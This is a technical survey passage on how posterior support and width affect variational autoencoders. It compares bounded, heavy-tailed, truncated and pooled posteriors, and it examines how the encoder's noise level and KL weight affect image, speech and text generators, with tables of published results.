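Qin and Huang (2024), in *Epanechnikov Variational Autoencoder*, use a bounded posterior for images. They looked for the shape that minimizes an upper bound on the KL to the prior, among all shapes with a given mean and variance. Their bound is proportional to $\int K(x)^2 dx$, where $K$ is the density, and the Epanechnikov density minimizes it:

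$$K(x) = \frac{3}{4r}\left(1 - \Big(\frac{x-\mu}{r}\Big)^2\right), \qquad |x-\mu| \le r.$$

Sampling from this density is easy, since the median of three uniform draws from $[-1,1]$ follows it with $\mu = 0$ and $r = 1$. However, the density is optimal only for the bound. If the prior is standard normal and the objective is the KL itself, the Gaussian is the best shape for a given mean and variance because it has the most entropy.

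Unlike an ordinary VAE, the model also has a uniform prior whose length $B$ the encoder chooses for each image. It adds noise from this prior to the code and replaces the KL divergence with a penalty proportional to $B/r$ in each dimension.

This penalty doesn't contain the mean, so it has the same weakness as an entropy bonus without a prior. Multiplying every $\mu$ and $r$ by 10 would cut the penalty tenfold without losing any information. The objective therefore doesn't prevent the noise from becoming negligible compared with the distances between the means.

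Qin and Huang scored reconstructed images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the features of a trained classifier, with lower scores being better. With 64 latent dimensions, the new model reduced the FID from an ordinary VAE's 12.5 to 5.7 on MNIST, and from 146.6 to 79.8 on CIFAR-10. With eight dimensions, it was slightly worse than the ordinary VAE on photographs of celebrities (CelebA), at 193.2 compared with 189.4.

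They attribute the sharper images to the bounded support, but a weaker penalty is an equally plausible cause. As the number of dimensions rose from 16 to 64, the ordinary VAE's score on MNIST hardly changed, while the new model's fell from 10.5 to 5.7. A model whose penalty leaves more dimensions in use would show this pattern whatever its support. The posterior, the prior and the penalty changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of support from that of width.

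### Latent variables between 0 and 1

A bounded support is the natural choice when the latent variable is itself a probability, such as the chance that a user clicks on an item. Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, use a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

$$f(x) = ab\,x^{a-1}(1-x^a)^{b-1}.$$

The density can be bell-shaped, U-shaped, rising or falling, depending on $a$ and $b$. Substituting a uniform draw $u$ into $(1-u^{1/b})^{1/a}$ gives a sample, so gradients pass through the sampling step as they do for a Gaussian. The Beta distribution has similar shapes but no such formula.

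Computing the formula directly fails when $b$ is large. With $b = 2^{24}$, single-precision arithmetic rounds $u^{1/b}$ to exactly 1 whenever $u$ exceeds 0.61. About 39% of the samples are then exactly 0, which lies outside the support, and their gradients are infinite. Wasserman and Mateos avoid the rounding by working with logarithms and switching between two accurate ways of computing $\log(1-e^x)$.

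Results were mixed in image VAEs, which used a uniform prior with the Kumaraswamy posterior and a normal prior with the Gaussian posterior. With one pixel likelihood, switching from the Gaussian to the Kumaraswamy posterior raised the reconstruction log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 from 1,241 to 1,256, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes from 37.9% to 41.5%. With another likelihood, the reconstruction log-likelihood fell from 3,716 to 3,637, while classifier accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.1%. These differences may not be due to the posterior family alone, because the prior changed with it. The reconstruction log-likelihood also leaves out the KL term, so a narrower posterior could raise it too.

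Another experiment compared three posteriors with the same support. A program had 2,000 turns to choose among 10,000 options, each with an unknown probability of a reward. In each turn, it drew a probability for every option from its current posterior and chose the option with the highest draw, so it still occasionally tried uncertain options. The program lost less reward with a Kumaraswamy posterior than with a Beta posterior or a Gaussian squashed into the same interval by a tanh function, and support can't explain the difference. Wasserman and Mateos attribute the Beta's poor result to its noisier gradients.

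### Heavier tails

A Student's t-distribution has the same support as a Gaussian but gives much more density to extreme values. Its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, control the tails. They are heavy when $\nu$ is small and approach the Gaussian's as $\nu$ grows. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *t^3-Variational Autoencoder*, use t-distributions for the prior, the encoder and the decoder. With $m$ latent dimensions and $n$ pixels, the joint density becomes a power instead of an exponential:

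$$p(x,z) \propto \Big[1 + \tfrac{1}{\nu}\big(\|z\|^2 + \|x - f(z)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)\Big]^{-(\nu+m+n)/2},$$

where $f(z)$ is the decoder's mean output and $\sigma^2$ sets the scale of its noise. The KL divergence between t-distributions has no convenient formula, so the objective uses the γ-power divergence

$$D_\gamma(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\|q\|_{1+\gamma} - \int q\,\Big(\frac{p}{\|p\|_{1+\gamma}}\Big)^{\gamma}\right], \qquad \|p\|_{1+\gamma} = \Big(\int p^{1+\gamma}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1+\gamma}},$$

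with $\gamma = -2/(\nu+m+n)$. It tends to the KL divergence as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

This divergence also changes how the objective penalizes narrow posteriors. An ordinary KL contains $-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|$, where $\Sigma$ is the encoder's covariance, and this term goes to infinity as the posterior narrows to a point. The new objective instead contains a negative multiple of $|\Sigma|^{1/(\nu+m+n-2)}$, which rises only to zero, so the penalty on a very narrow posterior is finite. Kim and colleagues show that a smaller $\nu$ weakens the push towards wide posteriors and lowers the width at which that push stops.

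Using heavy-tailed distributions in a VAE clearly helped on heavy-tailed artificial data. After training on a one-dimensional mixture of two t-distributions, an ordinary VAE generated no values beyond ±10 in 500,000 draws, and a statistical test distinguished its tails from those of the real data. The t³-VAE and an earlier model with a t-distributed decoder passed this test, but a model with a t-distributed prior and encoder failed on the full distribution. In one dimension, the shape of the decoder's noise therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the posterior. In two dimensions, only the t³-VAE passed the test in both tails.

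For images, the t³-VAE is much closer to a Gaussian model. A 64 × 64 colour photograph has 12,288 pixel values, and the encoder's distribution has $\nu + n$ degrees of freedom. With $\nu = 10$ that makes 12,298, which is practically a Gaussian. The small power of $|\Sigma|$ is also nearly a logarithm. When $n$ is much larger than $\nu$ and $m$, and $S$ is the posterior's actual covariance, the loss becomes approximately

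$$\tfrac12\Big[\|x-f(z)\|^2/\sigma^2 + \|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,S - b\log|S|\Big], \qquad b = \frac{1}{2\pi e\,\sigma^2},$$

plus a constant. Dividing all the codes by $\sqrt b$ turns this into the loss of a Gaussian VAE with KL weight $b$. The product of KL weight and decoder noise is then about 0.06, whatever the value of $\nu$. This fits with the observation of Kim and colleagues that results on high-dimensional data hardly depend on $\nu$.

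Their comparison on CelebA points the same way. The table gives FID scores.

| Model | Reconstruction | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| VAE with a wider prior | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| VAE with a KL weight of 0.05 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| t³-VAE, ν = 10 | 39.4 | 50.6 |

Reducing the KL weight achieves nearly all of the t³-VAE's improvement without heavy tails. The wider prior, meant as another control, should in principle change nothing, because the encoder and decoder can rescale the codes to compensate. Yet the VAE with the wider prior scores about 15 points worse than the ordinary VAE, so details of training or implementation can have a much larger effect than the remaining one-point difference between the t³-VAE and the VAE with a reduced KL weight.

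The advantage was larger on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the t³-VAE's reconstruction FID was 128.7, compared with 160.6 for the best VAE with a reduced KL weight. The Gaussian approximation doesn't explain this gap, and rare classes explain only part of it, because the t³-VAE also had a lower FID on the balanced version (97.5 versus 114.1).

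### Dropping discrete states

If the latent variable is discrete, $q$ can leave out states entirely. Suppose an image can contain any combination of four patterns, which gives 16 possible states $s$. A truncated posterior keeps the exact posterior on a small set $\mathcal{K}$ of states and is zero elsewhere:

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s,x)}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{K}} p(s',x)} \quad \text{for } s \in \mathcal{K}.$$

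The unknown evidence cancels, so a program needs only the joint probabilities of the states it keeps. This matters when there are 40 patterns instead of four, because 40 patterns have about a trillion combinations.

The usual derivation of the ELBO divides by $q$ and so assumes that $q$ is positive everywhere. Lücke (2016), in *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization*, extends it to distributions with exact zeros and shows that the bound simplifies to

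$$\text{ELBO} = \log \sum_{s\in\mathcal{K}} p(s,x).$$

Replacing a state in $\mathcal{K}$ with one of higher joint probability always raises this bound. Alternating these replacements with updates to the model's parameters never lowers it. If $\mathcal{K}$ contains a single state, the method becomes "hard" expectation maximization, an older technique that treats the best guess as certain. By Lücke's result, this technique also maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood.

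For example, suppose four states have exact posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Keeping only the first two and renormalizing gives probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The reverse KL is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$ nats, the forward KL is infinite, and the entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.66 nats. Keeping the most probable states never raises the entropy, so this truncation makes $q$ more confident than the exact posterior. The choice of states determines both the support and the width of $q$, so the two cannot be set separately.

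### Keeping every state possible

Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict its environment, does the opposite and gives every state some probability. At each step, one neural network computes a posterior over a set of categorical variables using the current observation, and another computes a prior over the same variables without it. If the prior gave a state zero probability, the KL between the two distributions could be infinite.

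*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the third version of Dreamer, prevents this by making each distribution a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. The purpose is to avoid infinite log-probabilities. With 32 categories, no probability can fall below 0.0003, which limits the KL to about 8 nats per variable. Of the changes discussed here, this one alters the support with the least effect on the width. If the network is completely certain, the mixture raises the entropy from 0 to only 0.09 nats.

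Researchers still use Dreamer's categorical posterior and learned prior. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) includes the KL divergence between them in the loss twice, once to train the prior with the posterior held fixed and once to train the posterior with the prior held fixed. As with free bits, lowering the KL below 1 nat, summed over all the variables, doesn't reduce either term.

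### Combining several encoders

Some VAEs have one encoder for each kind of input, such as a photograph and its caption. They have to combine the encoders' outputs, called experts, into one posterior, even when an input is missing. Suppose one expert is a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 3, and the other is a Gaussian with mean 8 and variance 1.

A product of experts multiplies the densities and rescales the result. For Gaussians, the precisions add, here to $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$, so the variance is 0.75, less than that of either expert. The mean is 7, closer to the mean of the expert with the smaller variance. If the inputs are independent given $z$ and the prior is flat, the product of the exact single-input posteriors is the exact joint posterior.

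The product is vulnerable to an encoder whose variance is too small. If the first expert wrongly output a variance of 0.1, the combined mean would drop to 4.4 and the variance to 0.09. *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a veto, because a single expert with low density in a region makes the product's density low there.

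They use a mixture instead, which averages the densities. In the example, the mixture has a mean of 6 and a variance of 6, with 2 from the average variance of the experts and 4 from the distance between their means. One overconfident expert can't override the other, but the mixture is less certain than either of them. If both experts were identical, the mixture would have the same variance as each expert, whereas the product would have half.

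The mixture can also make the model's samples less varied. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct a photograph from a code that came from the caption alone. *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where many images share one label. The codes from that label have the same distribution for every image, so they contain no information about which image to draw. The decoder therefore does best on this part of the objective by producing the average image of the class. In an experiment with two classes of points in the plane, samples from the mixture model gathered near the class averages, while samples from a product model did not.

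### Correlated errors and Hellinger pooling

Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, treat the experts' means as measurements of the same unknown with correlated errors. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall would have such errors, and averaging them would help less than averaging two independent ones. In their method, CoDE, a correlation $\rho$ between two experts gives a variance of

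$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

At $\rho = 0$ the combined variance is 0.75, the same as the product's. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 0.99, and the combined mean moves to 7.8, so the first expert adds almost nothing. Above about 0.58 the first expert's weight becomes negative. At 0.8, the largest value that Mancisidor and colleagues tried, the combined mean is 9.3, higher than either expert's.

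Mancisidor and colleagues' decoder still treats the inputs as independent once $z$ is known, so exact posteriors for the separate inputs would not need a correlation. The correlation can therefore compensate for errors in the encoders, but it doesn't follow from the model. They choose $\rho$ by cross-validation instead of estimating it from the errors.

Vo and Valera (2026), in *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, average the square roots of the experts' densities, square the average, and replace the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance in each dimension. The squared average minimizes the total α-divergence to the experts at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the divergence is symmetric. The mixture is the solution at $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the solution becomes a geometric mean, which resembles the product but has twice its variance when there are two experts.

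| Combination | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 7 | 0.75 |
| CoDE, correlation 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | 7 | 1.5 |
| Hellinger pooling | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Mixture | 6 | 6 |

Hellinger pooling stays close to the mixture when the experts disagree, as they do here. It becomes narrower when they agree, but never narrower than the most certain expert, so it can't represent the extra certainty that two independent observations should give.

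### Results with real images

The usual tests measure image quality and coherence, which is how well a generated image matches the other input. On matching sets of handwritten digits, house numbers and text, Mancisidor and colleagues found that CoDE had the highest coherence, at 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a mixture and 0.38 for a product model. The product model had the best image quality, with an FID score of 41 (lower is better), compared with 79 for CoDE and 154 for the mixture.

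Vo and Valera compared all four methods on birds with captions and on celebrities with lists of attributes.

| Method | Birds: coherence | Birds: FID | Celebrities: coherence | Celebrities: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.233 | 148.7 | 0.315 | 75.6 |
| Mixture | 0.688 | 225.8 | 0.370 | 95.1 |
| CoDE | 0.750 | 176.0 | 0.378 | 91.2 |
| Hellinger | 0.750 | 157.6 | 0.386 | 80.2 |

Hellinger pooling matched or exceeded CoDE's coherence and had better image quality. The product again had the best quality and the worst coherence. CoDE's bird results, including the standard deviations, are identical to those Mancisidor and colleagues published a year earlier, so they probably don't come from a new training run. Hellinger pooling was weaker when the model generated both the image and the attributes from a random code, with a coherence of 0.204 on the celebrity data, compared with 0.219 for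 CoDE and 0.209 for the mixture. Its bird images were also less varied than those of a mixture model with separate latent variables for each input.

Support explains none of these differences, because every method compared gives positive density to the whole real line. Width probably contributes, but the methods also place the mean differently and train on different objectives. The mixture model uses a multi-sample bound, and CoDE trains on every subset of the inputs with learned weights.

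The most direct evidence about width comes from varying only the correlation in CoDE. On images of digits against different backgrounds, Mancisidor and colleagues found that allowing correlation improved image quality, and that a higher correlation raised the estimated likelihood. Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of width, because changing the correlation also moves the mean whenever the experts disagree and have different variances.

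## Setting the encoder's noise level for image, audio and text generators

Many current image and audio generators use a VAE only for compression. The encoder turns an image into a small grid of latent vectors, and a second model learns to generate new grids, which the VAE's decoder turns into images. The second model replaces the standard normal prior as the source of new grids.

The second model is usually a diffusion model or an autoregressive one. A diffusion model trains on mixtures of a code $z_0$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, such as $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and learns to predict the clean code or the noise. It generates a code by starting from pure noise at $t = 1$ and removing the noise in small steps. An autoregressive model generates the latent vectors one after another.

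Engineers judge the width of the encoder's posterior in these systems by the quality of what the second model generates. There is usually no exact posterior to match. The decoder's training loss typically combines squared error with a perceptual loss, which compares images using another network's features, and an adversarial loss from a network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones. Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Latents (UL)* that without a likelihood-based decoder loss, the KL weight has to be set by hand.

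### Why noise in the code helps

*RB-LDC* (2026) notes that generated codes are never exact. The decoder therefore has to work with codes that differ slightly from any the encoder would produce. Suppose an encoder without noise places two images 0.001 apart. The decoder can still learn to tell them apart, but a generator error of 0.05 would make the choice between them almost random. If the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two images' mean codes have to be about 0.6 apart for the decoder to confuse the images only once in a thousand samples. The boundary between them is then 0.3 from each mean, so an error of 0.05 does little harm.

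Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, derive the effect of the noise on the reconstruction loss. If the noise is small enough for the decoder $D$ to be nearly linear around the mean $\mu$, the average squared error is

$$\|x - D(\mu)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,T(\mu), \qquad T(\mu) = \mathrm{tr}(JJ^\top),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code. $T$ measures the decoder's sensitivity. Because $\sigma^2$ multiplies it in the loss, training with noise favours a less sensitive decoder, and the generator's errors then cause less damage.

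Brittle codes are especially harmful in text, where a small error can change a whole word. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compress four tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector and train a language model to predict the next vector. An autoencoder without noise reconstructed over 99.9% of tokens with only 10 numbers per vector. But they found it practically impossible to train a good language model on its codes, because a small error could decode to unrelated tokens. Their final autoencoder uses 128 numbers with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.3 and still reconstructs over 99.9% of tokens.

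More noise sometimes made the language model worse. Shao and colleagues scored the model with BrierLM, a measure of how well its samples match real text, where higher is better. With 128 latent dimensions and no regularization, the score was 3.99. Adding a KL term lowered it to 3.48, because 71 of the dimensions collapsed to the prior and fed pure noise to the language model, which disturbed its training. Free bits, with a floor of 0.5 nats per dimension, raised the score to 4.13. Randomly dropping input tokens and latent values during the autoencoder's training raised it further, to 4.70.

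The decoder can also learn from the generator's actual errors. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) perturbs the codes during main training, then adapts the decoder to generated codes in a second stage.

### Variances that shrink to zero

The reconstruction loss alone would drive the noise to zero. The KL term opposes this, but developers of latent diffusion models often give it a weight of about $10^{-6}$ to keep reconstructions sharp. At that weight, Li and colleagues observed variance collapse, the opposite of posterior collapse, with a posterior variance of about $10^{-8}$.

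Training the encoder and the diffusion model together can make variance collapse worse. *GenFirst* (2026) explains that the encoder can then make the diffusion model's task artificially easy by shrinking both the noise and the spread of the means. If every code is close to the same constant, the diffusion model can predict it with almost no error. The decoder can still reconstruct the images from tiny differences between the means, because hardly any noise obscures them. Keeping the posterior's entropy high prevents this, because the decoder could not distinguish nearly identical means through substantial noise.

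### The KL weight in SpeeDiff

*SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu et al., 2026) trains a VAE and a diffusion model together from scratch and reports how the KL weight affects both, using two measures of image quality.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better) treats the classifier features of each set of images as a Gaussian, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariances $C_1$ and $C_2$, and computes

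$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Generation FID compares generated images with real ones, while reconstruction FID compares decoded images with the originals.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each image with its own reconstruction, pixel by pixel. It equals $10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error, so higher is better. Reconstructions that look realistic but differ from the originals can have a good FID but a poor PSNR.

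Training the VAE and the diffusion model together on the sum of their losses failed. The codes varied very little across images, and the diffusion model predicted the clean codes almost perfectly, but the images decoded from its predictions were poor. The generation FID was 33.95, compared with 13.02 when the VAE was trained first. Zhang and colleagues added a loss that decodes the diffusion model's estimate of the clean code and compares the result with the original image. This lowered the FID to 5.79, and changes to the architecture and an alignment with features from a pretrained vision model lowered it further to 1.69.

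They then varied the KL weight in this final system, training on ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. The third column is the average log-variance converted into a typical standard deviation.

| KL weight | Average log-variance | Typical σ | Generation FID | Reconstruction FID | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −123.31 | 10⁻²⁷ | 3.91 | 0.34 | 27.59 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −13.26 | 0.0013 | 2.48 | 0.39 | 27.33 |
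| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | −9.25 | 0.010 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 26.98 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −6.87 | 0.032 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 26.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.31 | 0.12 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 24.83 |
| 10⁻⁴ | −2.13 | 0.34 | 2.76 | 1.46 | 22.08 |

Reconstruction gets steadily worse as the weight rises, and the drop in PSNR corresponds to a squared error about 3.6 times as large. Generation improves up to a weight of $10^{-5}$ and then gets worse. The generation FID stays below 2 as $\sigma$ grows from 0.010 to 0.12, so the best region is broad.

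We can't tell from the sweep how much of this is due to the noise, because a larger KL weight also pulls the means towards zero, as the earlier split of the KL into an entropy and a cross-entropy showed. Zhang and colleagues report the widths in this sweep but not the spread of the means.

The first step of the sweep suggests that width explains only part of the improvement in generation FID. Raising the weight from 0 to $10^{-6}$ accounts for almost two thirds of the total improvement, yet $\sigma$ is still only 0.0013. If the means had a spread of about 1, so little noise would barely affect the decoder. Either the means had a much smaller spread, or the KL term helped in another way, for instance by controlling the scale of the codes.

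### The same variance with different results

Li and colleagues ran a similar sweep on a VAE trained before the diffusion model. They also tried replacing the KL term with a variance expansion loss, $\lambda/(\sigma^2 + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a tiny constant, plus a weak penalty on very large codes. Their generator was smaller than SpeeDiff's, so the FID scores are higher throughout.

| Regularizer | Posterior variance | PSNR (dB) | Generation FID |
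|---|---|---|---|
| KL, weight 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 27.12 | 23.12 |
| KL, weight 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 26.71 | 22.87 |
| KL, weight 1 | 0.07 | 25.45 | 23.18 |
| KL, weight 2 | 0.19 | 25.08 | 23.31 |
| KL, weight 8 | 0.94 | 22.29 | 27.54 |
| Variance expansion | 0.06 | 26.31 | 18.90 |

Changing the KL weight hardly affected generation until the posterior was close to collapse. The variance expansion loss gave an FID more than four points lower than a KL run with almost the same variance. In further tests with two kinds of VAE and two diffusion architectures, it lowered the FID by 2.5 to 4.4 points, while PSNR fell by less than 1 dB.

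A difference in scale may explain part of the gap. The variance expansion loss rewards larger codes, as an entropy bonus without a prior does, and the penalty that limits them has a weight of only $10^{-6}$. The means may therefore be further apart than in the KL run, which would make a variance of 0.06 smaller relative to the distance between them. This would fit the higher PSNR. But the KL runs range from almost no noise to almost complete collapse, and none has an FID below 22.87, so scale probably can't explain the whole gap.

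Li and colleagues credit variance expansion with adapting the noise to the decoder's sensitivity, but by their own derivation the entropy term in a KL does this too, and more strongly. When the noise is small, the entropy term gives a variance proportional to $1/T$, while variance expansion gives one proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. *RB-LDC* reports that the sensitivity matrix of one widely used VAE has a condition number of 408, the ratio of its highest sensitivity to its lowest. The variances in the most and least sensitive directions would therefore differ by a factor of 408 under the entropy term but only about 20 under variance expansion. For the same average variance, variance expansion would add more noise in the most sensitive directions than the entropy term would, which might better prepare the decoder for the errors that do the most damage. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

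The two sweeps also show that the same KL weight can produce very different variances in different systems. A weight of $10^{-4}$ gave a typical variance of 0.12 in SpeeDiff and about $10^{-7}$ in Li and colleagues' VAE. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how each program scales its losses. The choice of reconstruction loss also matters. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) finds that at a fixed KL weight, the KL to the prior falls steadily as the perceptual or adversarial loss gets more weight.

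### Noise relative to the spread of the means

Posterior widths from different systems are hard to compare unless the spread of the means is known, because the channel formula depends only on the ratio of the means' variance to the noise variance.

The typical $\sigma$ was 0.032 in the best SpeeDiff run and about 0.3 in the text autoencoder of Shao and colleagues. If the means had a standard deviation of 1 in both, the signal-to-noise ratios would be about 1,000 and 11. But if SpeeDiff's means had a standard deviation of 0.1, its ratio would be about 10, nearly the same as the text autoencoder's.

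The scale of the codes matters to the diffusion model as well. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) gives the signal-to-noise ratio at time $t$ in a direction where the codes have variance $\nu$ as

$$\frac{(1-t)^2\,\nu}{t^2}.$$

Halfway through the process, the ratio is 1 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.01 for one with variance 0.01. A diffusion schedule that suits one scale can therefore be wrong for another. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) keeps a small KL penalty because an autoencoder without one can learn codes of any scale.

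*NextStep-1* (2025), an autoregressive image generator with 14 billion parameters, normalizes each channel of its encoder's codes to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before adding noise. The noise's standard deviation is drawn at random between 0 and a chosen maximum, so that maximum is relative to the spread of the codes. Its developers found that more noise raised the generator's training loss but improved its images. The training loss is a poor guide to the best noise level because adding unpredictable noise is expected to raise it.

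Ke and Xue (2025), in *Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation*, control the scale of the latent vectors instead of the noise. They attribute poor autoregressive generation to uneven variances in a VAE's codes, which generation amplifies as each vector feeds into the next. Their model keeps all input and output latent vectors at the same length, and it reached an FID of 1.34 on ImageNet.

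### Fixed noise in LatentLM

If the encoder can't change the noise, the noise can't shrink to zero. Sun, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion*, used this idea in the σ-VAE, the autoencoder for their autoregressive model LatentLM. The encoder outputs only a mean. The program draws a single $\sigma$ for each example from a Gaussian centred on zero and forms the code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. The decoder therefore sees some codes with almost no noise and others with a lot. The training objective is to minimize

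$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \beta\|\mu\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The second term is the part of the KL that contains the means. Without it, the encoder could make the fixed noise negligible by spreading the means further and further apart.

To study the effect of width, Sun and colleagues trained versions with different constant values of $\sigma$ and used each with two image generators. LatentLM's images improved steadily as the variance increased, at least without guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the requested category. Autoencoders with very small variances, tuned for earlier diffusion models, worked much worse. The variance mattered little for a diffusion model that generates all the latent vectors together.

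Autoregressive generation is more sensitive because errors can accumulate. During training, the model predicts each vector from correct earlier ones, but during generation it predicts from its own slightly wrong outputs. The flat part of Li and colleagues' KL sweep agrees with the result for diffusion models. SpeeDiff is an exception, possibly because its encoder trains together with the diffusion model, so the noise also keeps the codes from shrinking.

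Fixed noise limits how much information each latent dimension can carry, so stronger compression may require more dimensions per vector. In Sun and colleagues' speech experiments, reducing the rate from 37.5 latent vectors per second to 15, with 16 dimensions each, lowered the similarity between the original speaker's voice and the reconstruction from 0.866 to 0.700. Doubling the dimensions to 32 raised it to 0.870. For newly generated speech, similarity fell from 0.655 to 0.545, then rose to 0.661 with the added dimensions.

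### Matching the noise to the diffusion prior

Unified Latents (Heek et al.) also uses fixed noise, but takes its level from the diffusion model. The encoder outputs a single code $z_{\text{clean}}$, and the system adds noise to it with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A diffusion prior, trained with the encoder, learns to remove noise down to exactly this level.

The noisy code is then the end point of the diffusion model's own path, and the KL to the prior has a simple upper bound:

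$$\mathrm{KL} \le \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[-\frac{d\lambda}{dt}\,\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\|z_{\text{clean}} - \hat z(z_t)\|^2\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_1|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio at time $t$, equal to 5 at the chosen noise level, and $\hat z(z_t)$ is the prior's estimate of the clean code. The first term adds up the prior's errors over all noise levels, and the second is the information needed to describe the code at maximum noise. Together they give an upper limit on the information in the code. A learned variance would add an entropy term, which Heek and colleagues avoid because earlier work found that it made training unstable.

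After this stage, they freeze the encoder and train a new diffusion model on its codes. They test the design on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels by changing one part at a time.

| Version | Bits per pixel | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.08, diffusion prior | 0.059 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| Noise of 0.007 | 0.008 | 28.27 | Not reported |
| Learned variance | 0.060 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
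| Weak KL to a standard normal | 0.121 | 1.81 | 7.80 |

When the noise level was too low, at 0.007, the code became almost uninformative, a form of posterior collapse. This is the opposite of what the channel formula would suggest for fixed means. Heek and colleagues explain that the prior couldn't model the codes accurately at such high precision, so information in the code added more to the loss. Training therefore left most of the information to the decoder, a powerful diffusion model.

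The encoder learned a variance that was added to the fixed noise. When the fixed noise was 0.08, the learned variance quickly fell to zero and the model became unstable. When it was 0.007, the encoder learned to add more noise, but the images were worse than those from the simpler design.

The amount of information in the codes can vary even when the noise level is fixed. If the codes have a variance of 1, noise of 0.08 allows up to 3.6 bits per latent dimension, but the first model in the table uses only about 0.5. Heek and colleagues control the amount with a factor that multiplies the decoder's loss. Raising this factor is equivalent to lowering the KL weight. Reducing it from 1.7 to 1.3 cut the information from 0.083 to 0.035 bits per pixel and the PSNR from 28.9 to 25.7 dB. A small generator did better with the less informative codes, scoring an FID of 1.42 instead of 1.77. A larger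 generator scored almost the same with both, at 1.37 and 1.38, and did best at an intermediate setting, with 1.31.

### Setting a bitrate for audio

The right KL weight is hard to guess in advance, so Seetharaman and Kumar (2026), in *Taming Audio VAEs via Target-KL Regularization*, choose the KL itself. Their VAE produces $S = 40$ latent vectors per second, each with 128 dimensions. Dividing the KL by $\log 2$ converts nats to bits, which gives a bitrate and a loss that pulls the KL towards a target:

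$$\text{bits per second} = \frac{S}{\log 2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z)), \qquad \text{loss} = (\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}})^2.$$

A bitrate of 7.68 kilobits per second (kbps), for example, requires a KL of 133 nats per vector. (The paper says 276, but both its formula and its measurements give 133.) Unlike free bits, which only prevents the KL from being too low, this loss also penalizes a KL that is too high. The reconstruction loss can still determine how much of the KL comes from narrower posteriors and how much from more widely spread means.

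The bitrate also allows comparisons with audio codecs that use discrete codes. In Seetharaman and Kumar's tests, their VAE reconstructed audio better than a nearly identical codec with discrete codes, and its advantage grew as the bitrate increased.

The bitrate is only an upper limit on the information, because the KL also counts any mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the standard normal prior. This mismatch can be large. In an experiment by Heek and colleagues, a VAE with a standard normal prior had a rate of 0.39 by its own KL, but only 0.26 when the same codes were measured with a diffusion model.

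Seetharaman and Kumar trained VAEs at five target bitrates, then trained generators for sound effects and speech on each VAE's codes. The kernel audio distance (KAD) compares generated sounds with real ones, much as FID does for images. The word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong.

| Measured bitrate (kbps) | Sound effects: match to text | Sound effects: KAD (lower is better) | Speech: word error rate (%) | Speech: speaker similarity |
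|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.65 | 69.76 | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| 11.56 | 70.67 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.68 |
| 19.69 | 68.80 | 2.28 | 1.98 | 0.67 |
| 37.06 | 68.99 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
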